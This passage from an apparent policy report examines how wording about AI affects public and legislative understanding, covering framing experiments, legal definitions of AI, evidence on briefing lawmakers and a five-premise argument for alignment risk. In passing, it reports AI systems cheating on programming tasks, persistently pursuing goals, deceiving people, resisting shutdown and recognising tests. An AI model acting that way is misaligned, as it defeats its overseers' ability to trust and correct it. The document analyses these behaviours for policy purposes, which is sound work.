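In a second experiment, 622 adults read about a system that either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated call-centre staff from recordings. Apart from the task, only the system's name varied. Depending on the name, average trust in the system that evaluated staff ranged from 2.48 to 3.67 on a seven-point scale, and average fairness ranged from 3.00 to 4.05. The ranges were narrower for assigning work. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating staff but the worst for assigning work, so the term can't be relied on to make every system sound trustworthy.

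Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, varied the description instead of the name. Their 954 participants saw pairs of invented products, one described in human-like terms and the other in plain ones. The 640 participants who were asked which product they would personally trust more chose the one with the human-like description 51% of the time, a difference from an even split that could be due to chance. The figure was also 51% when participants judged which product would work better for most users. For recommendation systems, about 56% of the choices on personal trust went to the human-like description, but one or two such differences are unsurprising when a study tests eight kinds of product.

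The experiment most relevant to legislators is by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave American adults seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems and analysed the answers of 815 people who passed a reading test. Half the versions used human-like language. For example, one said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety tests help and whether it is good for society.

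Hou and colleagues compared the changes in people's answers using a **Bayes factor**:

Bayes factor = probability of the results if the wording matters ÷ probability of the results if it doesn't

A factor well above 1 is evidence of an effect. One well below 1 is evidence of little or no effect, which an ordinary significance test can't provide. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect, and the other was inconclusive.

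A fifth group read articles warning of catastrophe from AI. The Bayes factor for a change in their view of AI's effect on society was 147,324, and for their confidence in safety testing about 37. One sitting was therefore long enough to change opinions, and what the articles said apparently mattered much more than whether they used words like "think". (The questions about safety testing differed before and after reading, so some of that second change may come from the questions.)

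| Experiment | Understanding of how AI works | Trust | Views relevant to policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Langer and colleagues | No results reported | Varied by up to 1.2 points out of 7 | Not measured |
| Inie and colleagues | Not measured | No overall difference | Not measured |
| Hou and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | Little or no effect |

These results do not settle whether words cause misconceptions. Hou and colleagues' reading test checked whether people had paid attention, not whether they could predict what a model would do. For language models alone, the results on loss of control and on the AI's own responsibility were inconclusive. Participants had heard language that describes AI as human-like for years, and reading eight pages of plain language may not undo its effect. In a more direct test, researchers would tell one group that a chatbot "learns" and another that "its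 developer trained it on data", then ask both groups whether scolding the chatbot would improve it.

### The dispute over "the AI decided"

Brookings objects to human-like terms mainly because they make it unclear who is accountable. If a law says that AI "makes a decision", readers may confuse the system's output with an institution's choice to act on it. People choose to use the system and set the threshold above which a score leads to a refusal. Brookings therefore recommends that laws use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software, and keep "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal effect. A statute should say which contractor runs the face-matching software, who trained it and what counts as a match, rather than saying that "AI verifies identity".

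This is good drafting advice, even though the evidence that human-like words change whom people blame is weak. Hou and colleagues' plain articles on recommendation systems repeatedly named companies as the ones using them, much as Brookings recommends, but this had little or no effect on how responsible readers held developers. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), people who saw the AI as a main cause of harm still held its developer responsible. When the researchers added the developer to the story, ratings of the human user fell, while those of the AI hardly changed.

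Blaming the AI could cost a victim money even if its share of the fault is later reassigned to the other parties. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) had mock jurors divide the fault for a harm among several parties including the AI system, and then divide it again without the AI. Suppose a juror first assigns 40% to the company, 30% to the AI, 20% to the user and 10% to the victim. If the company takes on the AI's whole share, it bears 70% of the fault and the victim's share stays at 10%. If the juror instead splits the AI's share among the others in proportion to their original shares, the company bears 57% and the victim 14%. Where courts reduce compensation by the victim's share, a victim who lost £10,000 would then get about £8,600 instead of £9,000. One participant in the study wanted "the people and company involved" to share the responsibility.

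The paper suggests treating a company that uses an AI agent like one that employs a person for the same job. An employer generally has to pay for a clerk's bad decision, even though the clerk made it. A legislature can therefore hold companies liable without first settling whether software "decides" anything.

Plain wording can leave out behaviour that matters for safety. Brookings says that AI systems do not choose their objectives. That is true of the training objective, but training can also produce a learned goal that nobody chose. An investigator could accurately write in an accident report that Mythos 5 "generated commands, which software executed". But readers would not learn that the model kept trying new routes to the flag for hundreds of actions, and would have no reason to ask what could have stopped it.

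Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) uses an experiment to argue for some human-like language about AI. Researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then recorded the pattern of activity inside the model for each emotion. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model repeatedly failed at a programming task, and peaked when it considered cheating. When the researchers strengthened this pattern, the model cheated more, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. Strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less.

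McDermott might have asked the researchers to call the pattern "G0034". That name wouldn't have changed the pattern's effect on cheating, but "desperate" helps people predict when the pattern will appear. It will also lead many readers to infer that the model suffers, which Anthropic says the experiment doesn't show. Anthropic sells Claude, and Brookings points out that technology companies gain from making their products sound human.

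Legislators can describe a system's aims without implying that it has feelings. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, calls agents goal-oriented because they behave in complex ways that "tend to bring about particular states of affairs". A law could use that idea alongside Brookings' advice:

> The operator shall report any case in which the system kept acting towards an outcome after an instruction to stop, and shall name the person who approved its use.

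This clause specifies who is responsible for the system and also covers persistent behaviour. It is longer than "operators must report rogue AI", but an inspector could apply it by reading the system's logs.

"Deception" is harder to replace. Summerfield and colleagues would use the word only when a model gives false information while internally representing the truth. A law that required proof of this would be hard to enforce. A ban on "materially false statements to customers" would be easier, but would also penalise innocent errors.

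### Publishers' rules

Scientific publishers' rules for authors show how a loose description of AI can become policy. Several of the rules Lin examined rest on general claims about what AI is. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science both say that AI systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". An editor who took this literally might assume that any original argument in a manuscript must be the author's own. Lin wants publishers to specify which tasks they mean and how reliably a given system performs them.

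Lin also criticises the Association for Psychological Science for warning that models can write text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks the association treats fluent language as the opposite of sound science and overlooks systems that check their claims against sources. The criticism seems a little harsh, because the association claims only that models *can* write such text, which is true.

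Clearer wording may not change what authors do. Lin cites an analysis in which about 70% of journals had adopted AI policies, mostly requiring authors to disclose their use of AI. Few authors disclosed it, and AI-assisted writing was about as common in journals with a policy as in those without one.

### Definitions in policy documents and bills

*Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) compared how AI researchers and policy documents defined AI in 2019. Of 86 researchers, 65% preferred to define AI by whether it reasons correctly or achieves specified goals rather than by its resemblance to people. In 40 documents from governments, companies and other organisations, 57% of the definitions compared AI with human thought or behaviour. Fifteen of the documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

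A definition can determine whether officials apply a law. In a separate survey by Krafft and colleagues, 80% of researchers agreed that automated licence-plate readers use AI, but earlier research had found that city employees did not think of them as AI. If a city passed a law on "AI systems", those employees might leave the plate readers out of their reports in good faith.

Defining AI by comparing software with people makes the definition unstable. Brookings quotes legislation about tasks "normally requiring human intelligence", and once software does a task routinely, a company can argue that the task no longer normally requires a human. Krafft and colleagues also worried that such definitions would draw attention to imaginary future machines and away from systems already in use. That worry is now outdated, because current agents do a good deal of skilled human work.

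Other definitions are unclear because they go round in a circle. Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2025), in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy*, a report from Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union, collected 1,804 American bills on AI and automated decisions. To study the definitions in a bill, they drew an arrow from each defined term to every other defined term it relied on, and had a computer look for loops. The AI Civil Rights Act of 2024, a bill in Congress, contains this one:

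personal data → de-identified data → process → personal data

Pham and colleagues would fix this circularity by deleting a few words from the definition of "process". Circular definitions in an older law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, have done more harm. The Act defines a "consumer report" partly as something that comes from a "consumer reporting agency", and it defines such an agency partly as a business that supplies consumer reports. Some data brokers have argued that they are not agencies selling such reports and are therefore exempt from some of the Act's rules.

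Legislators often copy one another's bills, so a bad definition can spread from state to state. A computer can check whether a definition is circular, but not whether it rests on a mistaken idea of how AI works.

### One definition tested on five systems

Krafft and colleagues recommended a 2019 definition from the OECD. The US National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 uses almost the same words, and other American laws refer to its definition. Under the Act, AI is a machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions" that influence real or virtual environments, for "a given set of human-defined objectives". According to a second sentence, AI systems use inputs to "perceive" environments, turn these perceptions into models "in an automated manner" and use the models to formulate options. It is unclear whether a system must do all this to count as AI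 or whether the sentence only describes what AI systems usually do.

| System | If only the first sentence is a test | If both sentences are tests |
|---|---|---|
| A spreadsheet that forecasts pension costs | Caught | Probably missed, because a person wrote the formula |
| A pretrial risk tool with points that officials chose | Caught | Probably missed, for the same reason |
| The letter filter | Caught | Probably caught |
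| A chatbot that writes a speech | Unclear | Unclear |
| An agent that chooses which files to delete | Caught | Probably caught |

Covering the spreadsheet is a mistake for almost any law on AI. Leaving out the risk tool is a mistake if the law is meant to protect defendants, who can lose their liberty because of a bad score whether a person or a training program chose the points. It is unclear whether the definition covers the chatbot, because a speech is not obviously a prediction, a recommendation or a decision. A lawyer could reply that the model predicts every token of the speech, but then the definition covers the chatbot only because of how it works internally.

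Under the second sentence, a company could also argue that its chatbot doesn't turn what it "perceives" into a model, because training finished before the product went on sale. A court might well reject this argument, but the drafters could have avoided it by covering systems that use an already trained model.

Krafft and colleagues liked the phrase "human-defined objectives" because it makes clear that the goals belong to people. This is a weakness when assessing alignment risk. An agent that had learned an unintended goal would probably still count as AI, since its developer and user had objectives for it, but the phrase could lead an inspector to check only their objectives and miss the learned goal.

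In 2023 the OECD changed the phrase to "explicit or implicit objectives" and added "content" to the list of outputs, so the definition now clearly covers the chatbot. The European Union's AI Act uses similar wording. According to its introductory text, the definition should not cover systems based only on rules that people wrote, which excludes the spreadsheet and may exclude the risk tool. A legislature that wants to protect defendants could instead regulate any software that courts use to estimate risk, whether or not it counts as AI.

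## What briefings change in legislators

Advisers who want a better definition in a bill usually begin by asking its sponsor for a meeting. A meeting can change a legislator in four ways, which are easy to confuse. The table illustrates each with a briefing about a benefits chatbot that gives claimants the wrong deadline.

| Outcome | What an adviser might see afterwards | Why it may not show an accurate mental model |
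|---|---|---|
| Attention | The legislator asks about chatbots in committee | Someone who thinks a programmer typed the wrong date could ask the same question |
| Agreement | The legislator supports the adviser's bill | The legislator may simply trust the adviser, or a colleague who signed first |
| Understanding | The legislator predicts that the source code will probably contain no rule about deadlines | One right prediction can be luck, so it takes several |
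| Better decisions | The legislator changes the bill so that inspectors ask for test results and standing instructions | The legislator may have copied the clause from someone who understood it |

Researchers know more about politicians' attention and agreement than about their understanding, because they can count clicks, signatures and votes without giving politicians a test.

### Attention

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States about AI and invite them to a webinar that December. Each office received one of six versions of the email at random. Two versions told a story, two gave expert information with a fact sheet, and two served as controls that only described the think tank. In each pair, one version was about economic and technological competition and the other was about ethics. The stories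 included the rivalry between America and China and the case of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

The researchers measured engagement by counting who clicked on a link, registered for the webinar or attended it. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, the paper on the experiment, reports that stories raised engagement by 34% over the control and expert information by 28%, and treats the two as equally effective. These increases are relative, so if 100 of every 1,000 offices had responded to the control email, about 134 would have responded to a story. It made no difference whether the email was about competition or ethics.

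Schiff and Schiff conclude that stories "appear to help legislators get up to speed quickly". The experiment doesn't show this, because nobody tested what the legislators knew before or after. Someone who believes that a programmer told the software to pick out Williams could click on that story as readily as someone who understands how training produces false matches. The results are a good guide to writing an email that legislators will open. Offices in states that had not yet passed laws on AI responded more, but so did legislatures with more staff and money, which probably need outside help least.

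Attention can also show in what legislators write. *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement* (Scott, Collier and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which researchers emailed up to 75 short summaries of evidence to 3,034 state legislators on health committees during the COVID-19 pandemic. These legislators published 24% more social media posts about COVID-19 that contained research language than 1,016 legislators who received no summaries. Posts with technical terms rose by 67%, while posts about producing or sharing new knowledge fell by 31%. A computer counted the posts by searching for phrases such as "data shows", so it would also have counted a post that got the data wrong.

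Crowley, Scott and colleagues, in *Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, tried meetings as well as documents. They randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to receive either publicly available resources or help from a team of researchers matched to the office's plans on child and family policy. Over six months, 23% more of the offices with a team introduced bills containing research language, which could be a summary of good evidence or just a call for another study. Staff in these offices also rated research 7% more useful for understanding issues, but no more useful for designing policies or winning arguments. Since only one of the three ratings differed, and only modestly, that difference could plausibly be due to chance.

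Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2024) found in *Science communication poses barriers in Congress for evidence based policymaking* that congressional offices mostly use science to support positions they already hold, so a bill may cite research that did not influence it. Legislators can also be indifferent to information that seems useful to them. Kalla (2018) found in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites* that most state legislators did not care to learn what their own constituents thought, and so misjudged it.

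### Agreement

Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, tested briefings on real bills in an American state legislature. A staff member of the bipartisan Veterans Caucus briefed 76 legislators, nearly all in person. The briefings covered 16 bills about veterans, but each legislator heard about only four, which Zelizer picked at random. The staff member gave them a short report on each bill, covering the current law, the problem, the proposed change and the cost, and stressed that the caucus had not endorsed any of the bills.

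Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they had been briefed on and 8.1% of the others. They probably learned more from the briefings than that a bill existed, because Zelizer found about the same effect for bills that reached a debate, which every legislator would have known about. Nobody asked the legislators what they had learned.

The effect was largest among legislators who often cosponsored the same sponsor's other bills, and close to zero among those who rarely did. The briefings seem to have helped legislators act on sympathies they already had. They also had little competition, since none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans. A legislator briefed on AI, by contrast, may also hear a different explanation from a company's lobbyist.

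Legislators also follow colleagues who seem well informed. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes research on legislators who joined a new committee mid-term. Their usual allies began to vote with them more often on that committee's subject. An adviser who corrects a respected committee member's mistake, or a lobbyist who misleads that member, may therefore change several votes, even though the colleagues who follow may have learned nothing about the subject.

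### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* reports 140 introductory meetings between September 2024 and February 2026. Parliamentarians attended 126, and the other 14 were with staff only. About 42% of the sample came from the House of Commons, 35% from the House of Lords and 22% from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

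The group's best-known figure comes from about the first 70 of these briefings. In May 2025, García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of parliamentarians were only "somewhat familiar" with AI and had mostly used chatbots occasionally for simple tasks, such as help with a speech. This is an adviser's impression of people who had agreed to a meeting about the dangers of AI, so the figure for all parliamentarians could be higher or lower. The estimate also doesn't cover whether they held mistaken beliefs about AI, only how familiar they were with it.

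García Martínez's accounts of particular misunderstandings are more useful. Some parliamentarians assumed that an AI system would have to be conscious or evil to scheme against its developers. Many were very surprised to hear that when AI systems deceived people or resisted shutdown, no engineer had programmed them to do so. Their surprise suggests that they had assumed someone had, and it may have helped correct that belief, as in Mason and Geller's experiment. Another parliamentarian expected a company's board to stop any project with unacceptable risks. That may be naive, but it is a belief about companies, so a lesson on machine learning would not correct it.

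At these meetings, ControlAI asks parliamentarians to sign a statement. The statement cites warnings that AI could cause human extinction, describes superintelligence as a security threat and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. By May 2025, one in three of the parliamentarians García Martínez had met had signed it. García Martínez regards a public stance as a "tangible, verifiable signal" that a parliamentarian understands the issue and cares about it. Signing is good evidence that they care, because endorsing an alarming statement can be politically damaging, and staff in Parliament had predicted that nobody would sign this one.

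Signing the statement is weak evidence that a legislator understands machine learning. The statement doesn't mention training, weights or learned goals. A parliamentarian could sign it while believing that careless programmers write dangerous instructions into AI, or that a machine will wake up and hate people. Another could understand training well and refuse to sign because extinction seems too unlikely. There was also no control group, so nobody knows how many would have signed after reading a letter, or after a meeting where they heard only which famous people had given the warning.

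lgonza and a co-author published an assessment of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site. They belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, and they declare this as a possible conflict of interest. They count 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, from more than 160 meetings, and compare this with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, took about five and a half years to win 246 parliamentarians. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on the European Union, won 87 MPs in about a year, with help from a sympathetic press. ControlAI was therefore fast, especially for a team of about three people with no contacts in Parliament. But the comparison is about speed, and a campaign can win signatures quickly whether or not its signatories understand the subject.

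According to the assessment, about 48.5% of parliamentarians signed after a meeting, well above the earlier one in three. The two figures may rest on different ways of counting meetings. If the rise is real, the briefings may have improved, but García Martínez also says that after the first 40 or 50 signatures, supporters began to introduce their colleagues, and MPs found it easier to join once people they trusted had done so. This resembles the behaviour in the Niskanen Center's example, and it could raise the number of signatures without anyone learning more about AI.

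### Understanding

In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues came closer to measuring understanding. They asked 764 Brazilian municipal officials, mostly mayors, to predict how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. Some then saw the result of a real trial and predicted again. On average, their predictions moved towards the result, and further when the trial was large. About a quarter of the officials didn't change their predictions.

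The experiment measured a belief rather than a whole mental model, since a mayor can adopt the right number without knowing why the programme works. But unlike the trials on attention or agreement, it had politicians make a prediction before and after receiving information. The results are also encouraging, because the mayors showed little tendency to dismiss unwelcome evidence.

Danish city councillors did worse on a simpler task. In 2014, researchers showed them invented figures on how many people were satisfied with two suppliers of a public service, either schools or road maintenance. The councillors had to work out from the raw numbers that one supplier satisfied 84% of its users and the other 75%. When the researchers called the suppliers A and B, 73% to 77% of councillors correctly chose the better one. In other groups, they called one supplier public and the other private. Danish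 politicians have long disagreed over whether public services should be supplied publicly or privately. Councillors whose views fitted the figures were then right 84% to 98% of the time, while those whose views conflicted most with the figures were right only 38% to 61% of the time.

Psychologists call this **motivated reasoning**, interpreting information to reach a conclusion one already prefers. More evidence did not reduce it. In another test, about rehabilitation services, the researchers gave some councillors one set of figures and others five sets that all pointed the same way. Where the private supplier was better, the gap between the two political camps was 28 percentage points with one set and 50 with five. In a related experiment, the researchers told some people that they would have to justify their answers. Members of the public became less biased, but politicians relied even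 more on their existing views, perhaps because voters punish politicians for inconsistency.

The Brazilian and Danish results differ partly because of the topics studied. Few Brazilian mayors had built a career on a particular estimate of how a children's programme affects test scores, while many Danish councillors had campaigned for or against private suppliers. The belief that programmers write a chatbot's answers currently seems more like the mayors' beliefs about the programme. No party has made it part of its platform, and a legislator can give it up without annoying anyone.

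This could change. Jacobson and colleagues describe how early American policymaking on AI seemed bipartisan before parties began to divide over it. If one party came to favour laws on disclosing source code, its members might resist hearing that the code won't contain the rule they want. Advisers should therefore explain how training works before a bill makes the explanation politically awkward. They should also let legislators ask basic questions in private, since few would ask them in front of journalists. Parliamentarians told García Martínez that they valued a meeting where they could ask "silly questions".

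### Letting policymakers test their predictions

Climate researchers have gone further by letting policymakers make a prediction and see it fail. John Sterman, who studies complex systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Linda Booth Sweeney gave 212 graduate students there a description of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, which said that people were emitting about twice as much as natural processes removed. The students then sketched how emissions would have to change for the amount in the air to rise a little more and level off.

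The answer follows from one line of arithmetic:

yearly change in carbon dioxide in the air = emissions − removals

The concentration levels off only when emissions equal removals, just as the water in a bath stops rising only when the tap runs no faster than the drain. 84% of the students drew a pattern that broke this rule. Many drew emissions levelling off along with the concentration but still exceeding removals. Most of these students had training in science, engineering or economics, so they could do the subtraction. They had apparently assumed that a system's output should look like its input.

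Someone with this mental model will think that governments can wait until the damage is obvious and then fix it quickly by holding emissions steady. Sterman and colleagues built C-ROADS, a simulator that lets users test such beliefs. A user enters a promise for each group of countries, such as a peak in emissions by 2030, and within seconds sees the effect on carbon dioxide and temperature up to 2100. American climate negotiators have used it, and teachers use it in a role-playing game called World Climate. Players negotiate as national delegations and enter their promises, which usually fall well short of the target, so they negotiate again.

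Juliette Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues surveyed 2,042 players in eight countries before and after the game. Afterwards, the players knew more about the climate, felt more urgency and were more willing to act. Those who felt more urgency tended to become more willing to act, but learning more facts was not linked to willingness to act. So a briefing that makes legislators keen to act may not have taught them much. The surveys had no comparison group, and few if any of the players were legislators, so the results don't show how much the simulator itself would teach a parliament.

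An equivalent for AI would have to be more modest, because C-ROADS rests on well-tested climate science and nobody has an equation for how likely an agent is to learn a harmful goal. A simulator that produced such a figure would mostly reflect its designers' beliefs. But a simple one could show how training works. A legislator could predict where the letter filter will put a letter from Harbour Road about library hours, watch it go into the urgent pile, and then try to prevent this by choosing different training letters. Like the climate negotiators, the legislator would learn from the wrong prediction and would not have to rely on the adviser's word.

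### Better decisions

It is hard to show that a briefing improved a decision, because researchers first need to know which decision was better. Hjort and colleagues therefore chose a policy with good evidence behind it. Several trials had found that sending taxpayers a reminder letter leads more of them to pay. The researchers invited a random selection from 1,818 Brazilian mayors to a 45-minute session on these trials, and 37.9% of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32% of municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were sending such letters. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. The average increase across all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, was about 4 points.

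The mayors' session on reminder letters is the best evidence that a short briefing can change what governments do, and the change lasted more than a year. But the session told mayors what worked, and a reminder letter is cheap, and a mayor can order one without understanding why people pay late. A legislator drafting a law on AI agents has no proven policy to copy, so a briefing has to help the legislator work out what a clause would do.

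Zelizer's experiment gives a less certain example. One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and the briefing criticized it. Briefed legislators were 16 points less likely to cosponsor the bill and 17 points less likely to vote for it. Zelizer finds this reassuring, but it was a single bill, chosen after the results were in. The sponsor had also corrected the error before the debate, so the briefed legislators were hesitating over a fault the bill no longer had. Briefings on AI can go out of date just as quickly, and advisers should tell legislators when a fact they relied on has changed.

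ControlAI's campaign has also led to parliamentary action. In March 2026, MPs proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it, but ControlAI helped to draft it, so the wording is weak evidence of what the MPs themselves know about AI. A better test would be to ask them what the power would do about copies of a model running abroad.

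### Who briefs legislators

Companies have the most access. lgonza counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department responsible for AI, industry voices outnumbered others by almost nine to one. The count comes from people who sympathise with a rival campaign, but it uses official records. Ministers also have good reasons to meet companies that know their own products. In the United States, García Martínez quotes a figure of 299 federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, though many of them will have worked on other subjects. Some parliamentarians told ControlAI that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits.

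AI companies have a commercial reason to describe their products as capable and well controlled, and ControlAI has its own reason to emphasise what nobody controls. Either can still explain training accurately, and a legislator who hears both may notice where they agree. If they disagree about how a system works, rather than about policy, the legislator needs to hear from someone with less at stake.

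Scientific fellows can fill this role. Wagstaff came to the Senate after 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, working on machine learning for space exploration, and had no product to sell. Akerlof and colleagues conclude that fellows face lower barriers to using science in Congress than the staff they work beside. But fellows usually serve for only a year and work for one legislator, who may mainly want evidence for a position already taken. Universities also run short boot camps on AI for congressional staff. These can correct mistaken beliefs among the people who draft bills, but their organisers don't appear to have published tests of what staff can predict afterwards.

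Some legislatures employ their own advisers. The British Parliament has an office that writes short, impartial notes on science and technology. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995 to save money, and now gets some similar work from its auditor, the Government Accountability Office. An office that answers to every party has a strong reason to be impartial, but it can be slow, and a cautious report may not correct a common misconception because nobody asked about it. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of health policy, every participant favoured creating or expanding independent research agencies, and one wished that bill ideas were "driven by evidence instead of lobbyists".

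Policymakers now consult chatbots too. *AI use surges among policymakers* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a survey of 2,060 American federal policymakers and senior staff by the consultancy Penta Group. In the survey, 27% said that AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and level with experts and web searches. Daily use was higher among Republicans (69%) than Democrats (57%).

A chatbot is available at midnight before a vote and can explain well how models are trained. But it can also make things up, and its maker has a stake in AI law. A staff member could ask chatbots from two rival companies the same question and take any disagreement to an independent office, though both chatbots could make the same mistake.

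### A trial that would measure understanding

A good trial would begin with local councillors, because there are enough of them to fill three groups. Researchers could invite them to a free 45-minute briefing on technology and randomly assign those who accept. The first group would get a briefing on how AI systems work that refutes common misconceptions. The second would get the same facts without the refutations, and the third would get a briefing on something else, such as cybersecurity. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the refutations helped, and the third would show what councillors learn from the news and from being tested.

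Everyone would answer a short set of questions before the briefing, straight afterwards and six months later, with different examples each time. The questions should ask for predictions:

| Question | Best answer | Likely belief behind a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot with no access to documents misstates a rule. Will its source code show an inspector why? | Probably not, because the error is likely to be in the weights | Someone wrote the answer |
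| A chatbot answers a million questions over the summer. Nobody updates it or trains it further. Will it have new abilities in September? | No | It teaches itself |
| An agent's repairs to a payroll program pass every automatic test. Can the ministry be sure that staff will get the right pay? | No, it should check some payslips | It wants what its user wants |
| A model fails 100 attempts at a dangerous task. Can a law treat it as unable to do the task? | No, other tools or more attempts might succeed | A test shows everything a model can do |

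A councillor who had only become more frightened of AI would tend to get the second question wrong, and one who had only become more trusting would tend to get the third and fourth wrong. A change of mood would therefore be unlikely to explain a higher total. Researchers should also record which wrong answers people choose, because a briefing might replace one mistaken belief ("someone wrote it") with another ("it teaches itself").

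Councillors should answer privately on a tablet, as the Brazilian officials did, because Danish politicians became more biased when they expected to justify themselves. The researchers could measure attention by recording who opens a follow-up email, agreement by asking about support for a real bill, and decisions by asking councillors to improve a draft clause that orders a company to "disclose the rule behind each answer". The people marking the clauses should not know who attended which briefing.

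The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. For the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the rule is roughly

people in each group ≈ 16 ÷ *g*²

where *g* is the size of the benefit, as in the trials of refutation texts. The cautious estimate of 0.3 from those trials requires about 180 people in each group, or 540 in all. If a third of them skip the final test, the trial has to start with about 800. That is a lot, but 954 Danish councillors answered the survey about public and private suppliers. A national parliament is usually too small. With 50 members in each group, researchers could reliably detect only a benefit of nearly 0.6.

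Groups that already brief parliamentarians could still run a smaller version at little cost. ControlAI could randomly assign the parliamentarians who accept a meeting to a briefing in the spring or the autumn, so that all of them would eventually get one. An independent researcher could ask them all the same few questions in the summer. Several groups could use the same questions and combine their results to reach a useful number of participants.

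## Framings for reasoning about alignment risk

A councillor could answer all four questions in that trial correctly and still not see how they relate to alignment risk. The argument for taking the risk seriously has several steps, and a legislator who misunderstands one may dismiss the whole argument or treat it as proof of disaster. Advisers often replace the argument with a short description of AI, such as "a tool" or "a product". Such a description is a **framing**, a choice of what to present AI as that makes some inferences easier than others.

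### The argument in five premises

1. A model's behaviour comes from training, and nobody writes it out.
2. Developers can test a model in only some of the situations it will meet.
3. A model can therefore do well in training and in tests although it has learned a goal that its developers did not intend.
4. The more a system can do and the more access it has, the more harm it can cause by pursuing such a goal.
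5. People may not notice the problem, or may fail to correct it, before the harm occurs.

If all five are true, a capable AI system with wide access could do serious harm in pursuit of an end that nobody intended. Mistaken beliefs can hide each premise or exaggerate it:

| Premise | Belief that hides it | Belief that exaggerates it |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour comes from training | A programmer wrote the behaviour, so an inspector can find it and delete it | The model chose what to learn, so its developer had no influence |
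| Tests cover only some situations | A model that passed its tests is safe everywhere | Tests show nothing |
| Learned goals can differ from intended ones | A model aims at whatever its developer or user asked for | Every model secretly wants to harm people |
| Ability and access raise the stakes | It only predicts text, so it can't do anything | A clever enough model can get into any system |
| Detection and correction are imperfect | Someone will notice and switch it off | Once a model misbehaves, nobody can stop it |

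The first premise claims only that inspectors can't establish a model's safety by reading its rules, so most of the evidence has to come from tests. Well-informed people also object to this premise, on the grounds that learned behaviour can be dependable. Surgeons learn their skills too, and no hospital has a written rule for every movement of the hand. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the premise alone proves that AI is dangerous, but it doesn't contradict the premise itself.

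Testing a sample of situations is normal and often works. A pollster can estimate how millions of people will vote by asking a thousand of them, if those thousand resemble the rest and answer honestly. Tests of an AI agent may not meet either condition. Users give agents tasks that no tester thought of, and models may be getting better at recognising tests. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators that they are.

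The premise about learned goals is the most disputed. Summerfield and colleagues' criticisms suggest that a model may have habits that vary with the situation rather than a goal it pursues everywhere. Habits can still do damage, as the Claude break-ins showed, but they are less likely to produce a plan that lasts for months. Someone who accepts this objection can, without contradiction, worry about reckless agents and doubt the most severe forms of loss of control.

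Briefings for legislators can also make this premise seem narrower than it is. The House of Lords Library's briefing for a debate in January 2026 explains misalignment mainly by "goal misspecification", in which developers set an objective that leads to unintended goals. A peer reading it could miss that a system can become misaligned even when its developers set the right objective. The game-playing program that learned to run to the right had been rewarded for collecting the coin, which was exactly what its developers wanted.

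Greater ability can also make a system safer. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owners fix them, and one that understands instructions better may follow them better. Whether this outweighs the extra danger probably depends on the task and on how much access people give the system.

The final objection, that detection doesn't need to be perfect, is persuasive for harm that people can repair, but much less so for harm they can't. Banks lose money to fraud every year and stay in business because they catch enough of it and can absorb the rest. The 2026 break-ins also came to light, and Anthropic changed its tests afterwards. The premise also doesn't depend on a cunning machine. The House of Lords Library describes a "passive" loss of control, in which people stop supervising a system because it works too fast for them or they trust it too much.

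The argument doesn't say how likely serious harm is. For a single system, a rough estimate would be

chance of serious harm = chance of a harmful unintended goal × chance that nobody corrects it in time, if there is one × chance that serious harm follows, if nobody does.

Nobody has reliable figures for these chances. A legislator who puts each at 50% gets a combined chance of 1 in 8, while one who puts each at 5% gets 1 in 8,000. Both could accept all five premises and understand machine learning equally well.

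### Five framings

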